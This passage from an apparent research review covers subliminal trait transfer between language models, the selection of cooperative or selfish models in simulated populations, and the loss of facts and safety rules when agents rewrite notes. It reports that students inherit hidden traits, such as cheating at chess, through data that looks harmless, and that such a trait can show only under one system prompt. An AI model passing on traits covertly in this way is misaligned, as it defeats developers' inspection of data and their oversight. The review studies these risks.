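The student often names the owl. The teacher's preference existed only as a line of text, so the procedure also moves a preference from text into weights, though very indirectly.

The strength of the effect depends on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A student trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, every kind of student acquired a strong preference for cats. This last result weakens the conclusion of Nief and colleagues, who saw the effect vanish under full fine-tuning and called it an artifact of LoRA.

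The 87% is close to a best case, though, because Feng and colleagues report each student at the step size that produced the strongest preference. When they instead chose the step size at which the student best predicted new number lists, which is closer to ordinary practice, students of owl-loving and dog-loving teachers picked up little of their teachers' preference. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried the prompt-based procedure on four models and got meaningful transfer in one. The procedure failed altogether to transfer a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans.

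A trait inherited this way may also depend on the student's context. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. One student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. Its weights were identical in both tests, so a developer who tested only with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the student had not inherited the trait.

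### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later work mostly agrees, though Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different bases. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

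*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on activations, the lists of intermediate values a network computes as it processes text. The prompt about owls shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which can also be added to a model by hand as a steering vector. The shift makes the word "owl" more likely and also affects which numbers the teacher writes, in a way peculiar to that network. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the effect on the numbers by learning the same shift, which also makes it more likely to write "owl". In a different network the same shift wouldn't produce those numbers, so the student learns to match them some other way, without becoming more likely to write "owl".

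The evidence for this account is fairly good. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's shift in the learned direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. The evidence for their rule predicting which traits will transfer is weaker. They could not steer Qwen2.5-7B toward a preference for frogs or rabbits, and neither preference transferred to students, but Feng and colleagues later transferred both in the same model using a rank-1 addition and a larger step size.

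A teacher's preference passes to a student from another model family more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions and a filter removes visible references to its preference. Feng and colleagues found that in one such filtered dataset, from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 still contained a word like "grace" or "reverence". After stricter filtering, students named Catholicism about half as often. Part of the seemingly hidden inheritance therefore comes from faint but readable traces in the text.

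### How much of a trait gets through?

A favourite animal is very different from a norm. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more demanding traits, again with data that had no visible connection to those traits.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
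| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat in a chess game it can't win honestly | Number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The French rule is the closest to a norm, because it specifies when to do something as well as what to do. Students never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name, so they inherited the condition along with the behaviour. But they followed the rule only a quarter as often as their teachers, and the three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. If a second generation lost the same proportion, about 6% of the original rate would remain, but a single step from teacher to student can't show whether losses compound this way. Dubiński and colleagues got this result by training on the teacher's probabilities. When they trained on sampled numbers instead, they needed 50 times as much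 data to get even a weaker effect. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test, full fine-tuning did not pass on the rule at any step size.

The ability to count letters did not transfer between model families. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

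Students may also acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, report that students sometimes develop such preferences, and Nief and colleagues noticed students of wolf-loving teachers naming the wolverine. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether students inherit a preference or just a concept, which the experiments can't separate because the usual teachers all favour the thing in question. The difference would be crucial for a prohibition, because a student of a teacher that refuses to delete files might inherit a readiness to bring up deletion without the refusal. The French result suggests that students can acquire more than a concept, but it did not involve a prohibition.

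These results show that a developer who trains each model on data from the last one in the same family can pass on an unwanted trait through data that looks harmless to every reader. Reading the training examples is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. Data unrelated to a norm would also be a poor way to pass that norm on deliberately, since the student gets only part of it and sometimes none.

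### Learning by watching the previous generation

Before researchers ran such experiments on language models, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of inheritance in small networks trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward. The paper examined whether several short generations could outperform one long lifetime with the same total experience.

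The agents had three tasks. In the first, they had to work out a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In the second, they moved around a seven-by-seven grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of them, and had to visit goals in an order they didn't know. In the third, the travelling salesperson problem, they had to find a short route through a set of cities when the positions of some or all of the cities were hidden.

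In both kinds of inheritance, newcomers learned by watching the best performer of the previous generation, which appeared less and less often until they had to act alone. In the in-context version, all generations shared the same fixed weights, and each agent learned by updating an internal memory. That memory was a list of numbers, so no text passed between generations. In the in-weights version, each generation started with random weights and trained with its predecessor present. It copied no parameters, and its training objective did not reward imitation. This is closer to distillation than to copying weights, but looser than distillation because the newcomer could ignore the demonstration.

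Agents that learned over successive generations outperformed agents that learned over a single lifetime on all three tasks, in both versions. On the digit task, in-weights agents with one predecessor to watch outperformed an agent that trained alone for the length of five generations. On the travelling salesperson problem, they needed two generations to outperform the lone agent and improved little afterwards. Part of the in-weights gain probably came from starting afresh rather than from watching a predecessor. Long-trained agents tend to get stuck in early habits, and Cook and colleagues found that resetting the last two layers of a lone agent also helped. Combining resetting with watching a predecessor worked better than either alone.

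The in-context agents had learned to learn from others in earlier training, alongside a guide that could see the hidden information but made mistakes. When the guide was too accurate, later generations improved less on the digit task. Cook and colleagues think the agents came to rely on copying and explored too little to improve on what they copied.

The study doesn't settle which channel is better, because the in-context agents faced a new problem in each test while the in-weights agents trained on one fixed problem. Training every generation from random weights is also hardly affordable for large language models. Two of the study's co-authors soon turned to inheritance without training in language models. Edward Hughes ran the donor-game experiment with Vallinder later the same year, and Joel Leibo worked on the study of 512 users by Willis and colleagues.

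### When whole models spread

Users can change which weights are common without training anything, by switching from one company's model to another's. Willis and colleagues, whose 512 simulated users copied one another's choice of model and of a selfish or public-spirited instruction, call that pair the genotype. It corresponds to the pair (ψ, C) of model and context. A user compares payoffs with a random peer and copies the peer's pair with probability

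1 / (1 + e^−(π′ − π))

where π′ is the peer's payoff and π the user's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and even the largest possible gap raises the chance only to 73%. Small advantages can still add up over 2,000 generations. The model and the instruction also mutate separately, each with a probability of 0.25% per generation.

The table gives the share of users on each model at the end, adding selfish and public-spirited users together. The totals don't all reach 100% because of rounding.

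| Game | Players per group | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Public good | 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% |

No model won in every setting, and the model that won in large groups was not the best one for everyone. In the public-good game, groups of only selfish Gemini strategies still did well because those strategies cooperated fairly often, while groups of only selfish GPT strategies earned close to the lowest possible total. Yet in groups of 64, GPT spread to nearly three quarters of users, almost all of them with the selfish instruction. A strategy that gives little does well among players who give more, so it keeps spreading until few of those players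 are left.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, selected among deployed models that were not instructed to be selfish or generous. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. Grok 4.20 gave far more than an equal share of the target, which is 20 units per player. The other four models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) gave roughly an equal share at every risk above zero.

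These habits seem to come more from the models than from the prompt's wording. Neutral wording barely changed the four models' average contributions at 10% and 90% risk. A prompt saying that only the player's own payoff mattered had a larger effect, but not at every risk level. At zero risk, where giving achieves nothing, it cut Claude's contribution from 18.0 units under the neutral wording to 0.3. At 10% risk, where giving nothing has the higher expected payoff, Claude still gave 19.8 units.

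Qwen tended to give 2 units in every round except the last, when it gave nothing. Suppose one Qwen agent does this in a group with five Gemini agents that each give exactly 20 units in total. The pool ends at 118, and at 90% risk the expected payoffs are 2.2 units for Qwen and 2.0 for each Gemini agent. If Qwen had given 2 units in the last round too, every agent would have kept 20. Qwen loses most of what it could have kept, but its expected payoff is still higher than that of the other agents.

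Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in games between the models, then calculated which model would prevail if agents imitated higher earners. In a population of only six agents, all playing in the same game, Qwen did best. At 90% risk, populations selected this way would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone picked the model at random.

With 30 agents meeting in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. In the example above, a single Qwen agent among 29 Gemini agents would still earn 2.2, while each Gemini agent would have only a 17% chance of being in its group and would earn about 16.9 on average. The change already appeared with seven or eight agents, but it did not hold under weak selection. Removing one of the candidate models could also change which model was favoured.

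Adding more tables helped cooperation in the study by Huynh and colleagues, while adding more players to each game hurt it in the simulation by Willis and colleagues. Willis and colleagues kept the total at 512 users, and larger games made each contribution matter less to the user who made it. Huynh and colleagues kept six players in each game, and the additional tables allowed agents at a successful table to be compared with those at a failed one.

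## How much of what an agent learned survives being written down?

How much survives depends on whether the model copies a text word for word, rewrites a text it received, or summarises its own experience in a new one. Only copying is close to perfect. The donor game used copying for survivors and rewriting for newcomers. Agents on long jobs rely more on summaries. When an agent's context fills up, or another agent takes over, a short note replaces the full record of what the first agent saw and did.

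### Copying word for word

A model retyping a text usually reproduces it exactly, but unlike a program copying a file, it sometimes makes mistakes. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models copy random letters almost flawlessly, but often stop too early or run on too long when a string contains long runs of one letter. Models seem to copy by finding where the last few characters they wrote appear in the source, then writing whatever comes next. This would be hard in a long run of one letter, because every position looks the same.

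In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed to copy many strings of zeros and ones. Accuracy on longer strings often fell well below 50%. The researchers chose strings full of repeats, but a written norm, such as a sentence about cooperation, has hardly any, so this weakness is a bigger threat to notes that hold tables of measurements.

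Copying also gets harder when the model must find the passage first. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to extract clauses from contracts and reproduce them exactly in a structured format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 56% of the answers exactly right. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got 16%, but 96% after fine-tuning on the task, so most of its early errors probably came from the format or from starting or stopping in the wrong place. Some errors were in the copying itself, such as a capital P that became lowercase in the middle of a random key. An operator who wants a norm to reach every successor unchanged should therefore have a program paste it in rather than ask a model to repeat it.

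### Rewriting a text again and again

Rewriting does more damage. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item described a lorry driver fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the item described a bus being fined. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation. When the same model translated news articles through French, they lost facts less than a quarter as fast. Stricter instructions and less random word choice also reduced the damage.

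The best measurements on stronger models come from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). Laban and colleagues built 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography, each around a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each editing task was paired with another that reversed it. For example, a model might split a charity's ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order in a fresh session. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage. Each field has its own scoring program that ignores harmless changes. If a recipe calls for 200 g of butter, changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

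Each model went through ten such round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives average scores for four of the 19 models. A score of 100 means the document came back intact.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The damage slows but does not stop. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share in every round trip as in the first, 56% would have remained after 20 edits instead of 71.5%. In a longer test, it was down to 58.7% after 100 edits. Part of the slowing comes from repetition, because each document had only five to ten tasks. Models that repeated a single task throughout ended about 20 points higher than models that cycled through several.

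Individual documents came through most round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, though these averages suggest a gradual decline. Such sudden losses account for at least 80% of the total damage in every model. By the twentieth edit, 55% of GPT-5.4's documents had had at least one, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. An inherited text could likewise pass several checks in a row and then lose an important part in the next rewrite.

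Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption. If a document had n elements (ingredients, say), m of them came back, and the score was s, then

deletion = 1 − m/n

corruption = m/n − s

If a recipe comes back with nine of its ten ingredients and a score of 0.7 out of 1, it has lost 0.1 to deletion and 0.2 to corruption, meaning content that is still there but wrong. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage in the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% in the two Claude 4.6 models, where the rest was corruption. Corruption is harder for a reader to notice than deletion, which can be detected by comparing lengths.

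These results are probably too pessimistic for short written strategies. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of a 1,000-token document and 59.9% of a 10,000-token one, and a strategy or norm is usually much shorter than either. The tasks also demanded thorough reorganisation. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later statement about the same study, describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that commercial systems can add checks between steps. It puts the loss in Python code below 1%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and scores had risen from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

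### Worlds with hidden rules

When an agent writes down what it learned from experience, there is usually no original to compare its notes with, as there would be for a document. If its successor fails, either the agent never understood the task or it understood and did not write that down, and on real jobs nobody can tell which. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, got around this by building small worlds whose rules are a known list of facts.

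Each of the 56 worlds is a text game with a hidden goal. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The states of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and only after one further move. The game ends if the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves. The names in these worlds are invented words, so the agent can't guess the rules from its training. A row of five marks shows its progress, and its score for one game, or "life", is the highest mark it reached.

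The rules of every world fit into a 300-character note, which the designer wrote as a benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with that note and 0.6% without it. A low score therefore means that the agent did not know the rules. Each life starts from a different layout, so a rule helps a successor a great deal, while an exact sequence of moves doesn't help at all.

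Liu compared six conditions. The letter stands for the average score.

| Condition | What the player has from the past | What the writer of the note can see |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | No note |
| Relay (R) | A 300-character note | The previous note and its own life |
| Compaction relay (C) | A 300-character note | The same, plus the record of all earlier lives |
| Record relay (F) | The full record of all earlier lives | No note |
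| Memory (M) | Everything, since one agent plays all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle (O) | The designer's note | The designer knows the rules |

In the relays, eight agents play one life each. Scores for the relays and for Memory are averages over lives five to eight, when there has been time to learn. All six models learned less in the ordinary relay than as a single agent with its whole history.

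| Model | S | R | M | M − R | Share of learning lost | Eight generations equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 0.44 | 19% | 4.0 lives |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 0.64 | 26% | 4.1 lives |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.9 lives |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 0.59 | 48% | 2.5 lives |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 0.26 | 30% | 3.9 lives |
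| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 0.43 | 39% | 3.0 lives |

The share of the gain lost is (M − R)/(M − S). GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.45 marks more than an uninformed player when it kept its history (M − S), but 0.64 of those marks were lost when it passed on notes instead (M − R), a loss of 26%. The last column gives the life in which the single agent reached the score of the eighth agent in the chain. For four of the six models, this took about four lives. The chains were still improving at the end, so inheriting notes worked, but more slowly than keeping memory.

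### Where the loss comes from

A relay differs from a single agent with a memory in more than one way. The player changes, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each note builds on another note. Liu's extra conditions change one of these at a time, so the total loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing the agent, F − C is the loss from compressing the record once, and C − R is the loss from compressing it repeatedly. The three add up to exactly M − R because F and C cancel. Liu measured all three losses for three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where it had lost the most.

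| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

A new agent that read the complete record did about as well as the agent whose experience it recorded, and slightly better with GPT-6 Astra, so replacing the agent caused no measurable loss. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from basing new notes on earlier ones. When the writer could also see the full record, notes of the same length, 300 characters, recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarising a full record.

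The 70% and 82% figures are probably somewhat too high. Liu picked these worlds because the relay had done badly there compared with memory. Some of those relays must have been unlucky, so almost any new set of runs would have looked better. On all 56 worlds, where this problem does not arise, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or 61%.

Longer notes also helped. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with notes of 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but no better with 3,000. A longer note can include raw observations that the writer doesn't yet understand. Changing the instructions made little difference. Asking for a revision of the old note raised the score from 1.65 to 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open lowered it to 1.57.

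Liu's explanation is that a note carries conclusions, while some rules take several lives to work out. In the world with the dials, one life shows only a few of the lamp settings. An agent can't tell what those settings mean, so it leaves them out of its note, and the next agent can't compare them with the ones it sees. The losses support this explanation. The relay lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 that took it three or four, and 1.01 in the remaining 23. Weaker models lost little in the hardest worlds because they had learned little there that they could pass on.

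A norm such as "help those who helped others" would probably survive being written down, because it is already a finished conclusion, and Liu's agents passed on finished conclusions well. A norm that a population has to discover, such as how severely to treat an agent that refused to help a miser, is a harder case, because one agent may see too few examples in its life to learn anything from them.

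### How long does one fact last?

Liu also tracked individual facts. A separate model read each note and answered multiple-choice questions about the world's rules, with "the note does not say" as an option. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time, presumably because the new agent had usually discovered it independently. Only 6% of the facts in late notes were wrong.

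These rates allow a rough forecast. Let x be the share of facts that a note states correctly, k the probability that a correct fact survives, and g the probability that a missing one appears. The next note then has a share of

x′ = kx + g(1 − x)

This stops changing when gains equal losses, at

x* = g / (1 − k + g) = 0.14 / (0.11 + 0.14) = 56%

GPT-6.1 Sol's first notes contained 30% of the facts. Starting from there, the formula predicts 48% for the fifth note and 53% for the eighth; the actual share reached 50% by the fifth note and stayed there. For GPT-6 Astra, with rates of 87% and 15%, the formula predicts a ceiling of 54%, and Astra's notes also levelled off at 50%. The formula is approximate because it treats wrong facts as missing and assumes the same chances for every fact. In worlds like the one with the dials, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes contained only 17% of the facts.

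If missing facts never came back, half of the facts that were right at the start would be gone after six more notes, and 39% (0.89⁸) would remain after eight. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the new agent must have rediscovered some of the facts in the 89% after they dropped out of the inherited material. If it rediscovered them as often as it did other missing facts, the text alone preserved about 87% per step, which would leave a third after eight.

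Many safety rules are hard to relearn once the written version is lost. An agent that no longer has the line about asking a person before deleting files will usually delete them without any trouble, so it has no experience that would teach it the rule again. A reciprocity rule is easier to relearn, because an agent that gives to misers soon notices that it gets little back. The 89% figure shouldn't be applied to norms, though, because Liu's agents were deciding what would help the next player win. A model may treat a standing instruction with more care, or with less, since agents also lose rules when they summarise long sessions. If a program copies the line, the rule always survives (k = 1).

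### Chains of people

Liu modelled the experiment on a 2021 study in which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had people play unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each person had two lives and then left a message for the next player. By Liu's account, the chains improved about as fast as individuals who had unlimited lives, but all six models did worse in chains.

Tessler's and Liu's results don't show that people write better notes than agents, because the two experiments differed. Tessler's human players had two lives each, so every writer had seen more of the game than Liu's agents had. Liu's successor agents also started in a new layout, so passing on a route was useless, and many of the worlds were too complicated for anyone to work out in one life. Tessler's players revised the message they had inherited, but revising inherited notes helped GPT-6.1 Sol only a little. Liu's worlds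 have a graphical version that people can play, so people and agents could be compared directly.

### Does cumulative evolution need faithful copying?

Researchers who study human culture have argued for decades about whether improvements can build up when copying is this poor. Richard Dawkins introduced the meme, a unit of culture that spreads by copying, in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He named copying-fidelity as one of three qualities of a successful replicator, along with a long life and many copies. Fidelity matters because an improvement has to last long enough for selection to spread it. Dawkins was unsure whether memes are copied faithfully enough. Aunger, who thinks that memes matter only if they are replicators, concedes that it has been difficult to define "replicator" in a way that covers genes, prions, computer viruses and memes.

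The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that each item in a chain can help cause a nearly identical successor without being copied. Suppose ten language-model agents in a row write "help those who helped others", each after reading the previous agent's note. If the model would have written that sentence after reading any note on the subject, the similarity comes from the model, not from the notes. To find out, an experimenter has to change one agent's note and check whether the next agent's note changes with it.

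Sperber argues that people mostly reconstruct ideas from partial evidence, and that their minds pull the ideas toward forms that are easy to think, called attractors. He, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer concluded that attractors overwhelm selection, and that models of culture borrowed from genetics are therefore misguided. Stories retold along a chain of language models also drift toward attractors.

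Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted these premises for the sake of argument and showed that the conclusion does not follow. In their first model, an idea is a number x between 0 and 1. At 0 a person thinks that the moon has goals and moods, and at 1 that it is just a rock. Learners who observe someone with an x below 0.6 infer a value closer to 0, and otherwise a value closer to 1. They also pay slightly more attention to people with a high x. The Price equation, which holds for any kind of inheritance, separates the two effects:

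w̄ Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(w Δx)

Here w is how often others learn from a person and w̄ is its average. The covariance measures selection, and the last term measures the changes that learners make. In Henrich and Boyd's simulation the attractors were strong, halving the remaining distance at every step, and the advantage from selection was at most 5%. Within a few generations almost everyone was near 0 or 1. After that the attractors had nothing left to change, and the share of people p near 1 followed the ordinary equation for two competing genes:

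Δp = p(w₁ − w̄)/w̄

where w₁ is the value of w at x = 1. If 40% of people start on that side, the share grows by 1.2 percentage points in the first generation and reaches 95% after about 70. Strong attractors thus do the work of accurate copying, and weak selection decides which of them wins.

In Henrich and Boyd's second model, ideas are discrete and copying is very inaccurate, but stable traditions still form. Learners can compensate for poor copies by learning from several people. If each observation is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a learner who adopts the majority view among five is right 94% of the time. In a third model, ideas vary continuously and learners miss some of the content and change some of it, and Henrich and Boyd find plausible conditions under which improvements still accumulate. Sperber has since moved closer to this position. In *Defining and explaining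 culture*, Sperber and Claidière (2008) say that much of the disagreement is only apparent, and ask how much of transmission preserves ideas and how much constructs them.

Others still put copying fidelity first. In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland argued from simulations that how fast a population loses traits matters more for cultural accumulation than how fast it invents or combines them. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* cites them and gives the usual reason, which is that poor copying forces everyone to reinvent large parts of a skill, which limits how complex the skill can become. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, species that already relied on social learning developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions only if fidelity exceeded 0.85. Species that started without social learning needed nearly perfect fidelity.

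How much fidelity matters probably depends on what people are passing on. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* argues for copying a technique exactly when the learner can't work out its purpose. It cites an experiment in which preschool children imitated actions more exactly when an adult presented the actions as a convention than when the adult presented them as a means to an end. Agents can't work out the purpose of many of the safety rules they inherit, so a successor that reconstructs a rule from its apparent purpose may get it wrong.

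Liu's data partly support both sides. The ceiling x* depends only on the ratio of g, the rate of rediscovery, to 1 − k, the rate of loss. Either halving the rate of loss or doubling the rate of rediscovery would raise it from 56% to 72%. So fidelity matters no more than rediscovery for facts that agents keep rediscovering, but only fidelity matters for rules that they never rediscover, because g is then zero.

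The data don't test Henrich and Boyd's argument, because every agent in a relay has one parent and nothing selects among the notes. A population in which newcomers read several notes, and the worst notes disappear, might do considerably better. It would still need more than one attractor, because if every agent runs on the same model, and that model pulls all notes on a subject toward a single wording, there are no differences to select among. The prompts that Chong and colleagues evolved for negotiation are a closer test, since they improved more when a program appended the inherited rules than when a model rewrote everything, although those populations also lost variety.

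Some evidence also goes against the broad claim in Liu's title. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies, describes experiments in which people improved a design over several generations without understanding why it worked. They only had to copy the successful versions. Unlike a 300-character note, an object carries information that its maker can't put into words. Liu's record relay worked the same way because the raw record contained observations that no earlier agent had understood. A copied weight file also passes on abilities that nobody has described.

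## Is this inheritance Lamarckian, and does that make adaptation faster?

An agent that writes down what it learned passes on knowledge it did not inherit. This is Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on changes they acquire by using or neglecting parts of their bodies. Text and weights can each carry Lamarckian inheritance, if anything an agent learned during its life reaches its successor, or Darwinian inheritance, if nothing does. Lamarckian inheritance can make adaptation much faster, but agents that learn quickly can also pick up the wrong lessons quickly.

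### Darwin, Weismann and Baldwin

Under Darwinian inheritance, offspring receive what their parents were born with, apart from random changes. A parent's experiences affect how many offspring it has but not what they inherit. In the late nineteenth century, the German biologist August Weismann explained why animals inherit this way. Only the germ cells, which become eggs and sperm, carry heredity. They give rise to the rest of the body, but changes in the body can't alter what they carry. Biologists call this the Weismann barrier, and it is why a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strength their parent gained from work. When Weismann cut the tails off several generations of mice, their young still grew normal tails.

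Agents have a Weismann barrier only if somebody builds one. The system that Zhao and Zhao describe has a partial one because a new agent doesn't inherit its parent's private memories.

Learning can speed up evolution even when organisms can't pass on what they learn. This is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, and Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated it in 1987. Their organisms had 20 genes, each of which fixed one connection in a small network, correctly or incorrectly, or left it open for learning. Only one of about a million possible networks was useful, and near misses gave no advantage, so without learning there were almost no differences in fitness for selection to act on. But each organism could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections. An organism with ten correct genes and ten open ones had about a 62% chance of finding the useful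 network. One with fifteen correct genes and five open ones usually found it quickly and so had more offspring. Correct genes therefore spread, even though no organism passed on the settings it had learned.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose a developer wipes every agent's notes at the end of each job and keeps the models whose agents learned new jobs fastest. Later models would learn faster, even though no agent passed its lessons to another.

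### Which agents inherit what they learned?

Inheriting a prompt that a model has paraphrased blindly is not Lamarckian, because nothing the agent did or saw affects the new wording. This is true even if the rewriting pushes the prompt in a particular direction. Suzuki and Arita's mutations made personalities more cooperative or more selfish, but no agent's experience influenced which, so this was biased mutation.

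The donor game is a borderline case. Its agents kept the same written strategy for life, so they had no improved strategy to pass on. But newcomers saw the survivors' final scores and could guess which advice had worked, so they inherited a little of the earlier agents' experience. The notes in Liu's relays are clearly Lamarckian, since each agent wrote down what it had discovered about the world it played in.

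Inheritance through weights can also be either Lamarckian or Darwinian. Population-based training is Lamarckian because it copies networks after they have trained. If thousands of people download a published model and nobody trains it further, its spread is Darwinian, even if it replaces every rival.

| | Nothing learned in life passes on | Something learned in life passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A prompt that a program copies or a model paraphrases blindly | A note that an agent writes from its own experience |
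| Weights | A fixed model file that spreads because users prefer it | Weights that training on an agent's attempts has changed |

The philosopher David Hull denied that cultural evolution is Lamarckian. In Lamarckian inheritance, a characteristic that the body acquires alters the hereditary material. If ideas correspond to genes, a person who learns an idea and teaches it has acquired a gene and passed it on, but no characteristic has altered a gene. If ideas correspond to characteristics, they pass directly between people without any genes. Passing on something acquired is not enough to make inheritance Lamarckian, since a dog does that when she catches fleas and gives them to her puppies.

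Defenders of the label, such as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, reply that teaching and writing pass what one generation learns directly to the next, and that this is why culture changes so much faster than genes. A more exact reply for agents is that Hull's argument fits an agent that forwards a peer's note unchanged, but not one that writes its own. If the inherited text is the genotype and conduct is the phenotype, an agent that acts, sees what happens and writes a new rule has let its phenotype change its genotype, which Weismann ruled out for animals. Training an agent on its own attempts likewise lets its conduct change its weights.

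Susan Blackmore, a psychologist who writes on memes, distinguishes copying a recipe from copying the soup. A successor that reads its predecessor's note copies the recipe, while one that trains on its predecessor's behaviour copies the soup, including any mistakes the predecessor made in carrying out its strategy.

### How much faster is it?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare Darwinian and Lamarckian populations in the same model. Every individual chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation the environment favours a with probability p, for everyone at once. Individuals that chose the favoured action have m offspring, and the rest have none. The expected logarithm of a lineage's growth is

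I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. If a succeeds 80% of the time, the best lineage chooses it 80% of the time. A lineage that always chose a would grow faster in most generations but die out the first time b succeeded.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

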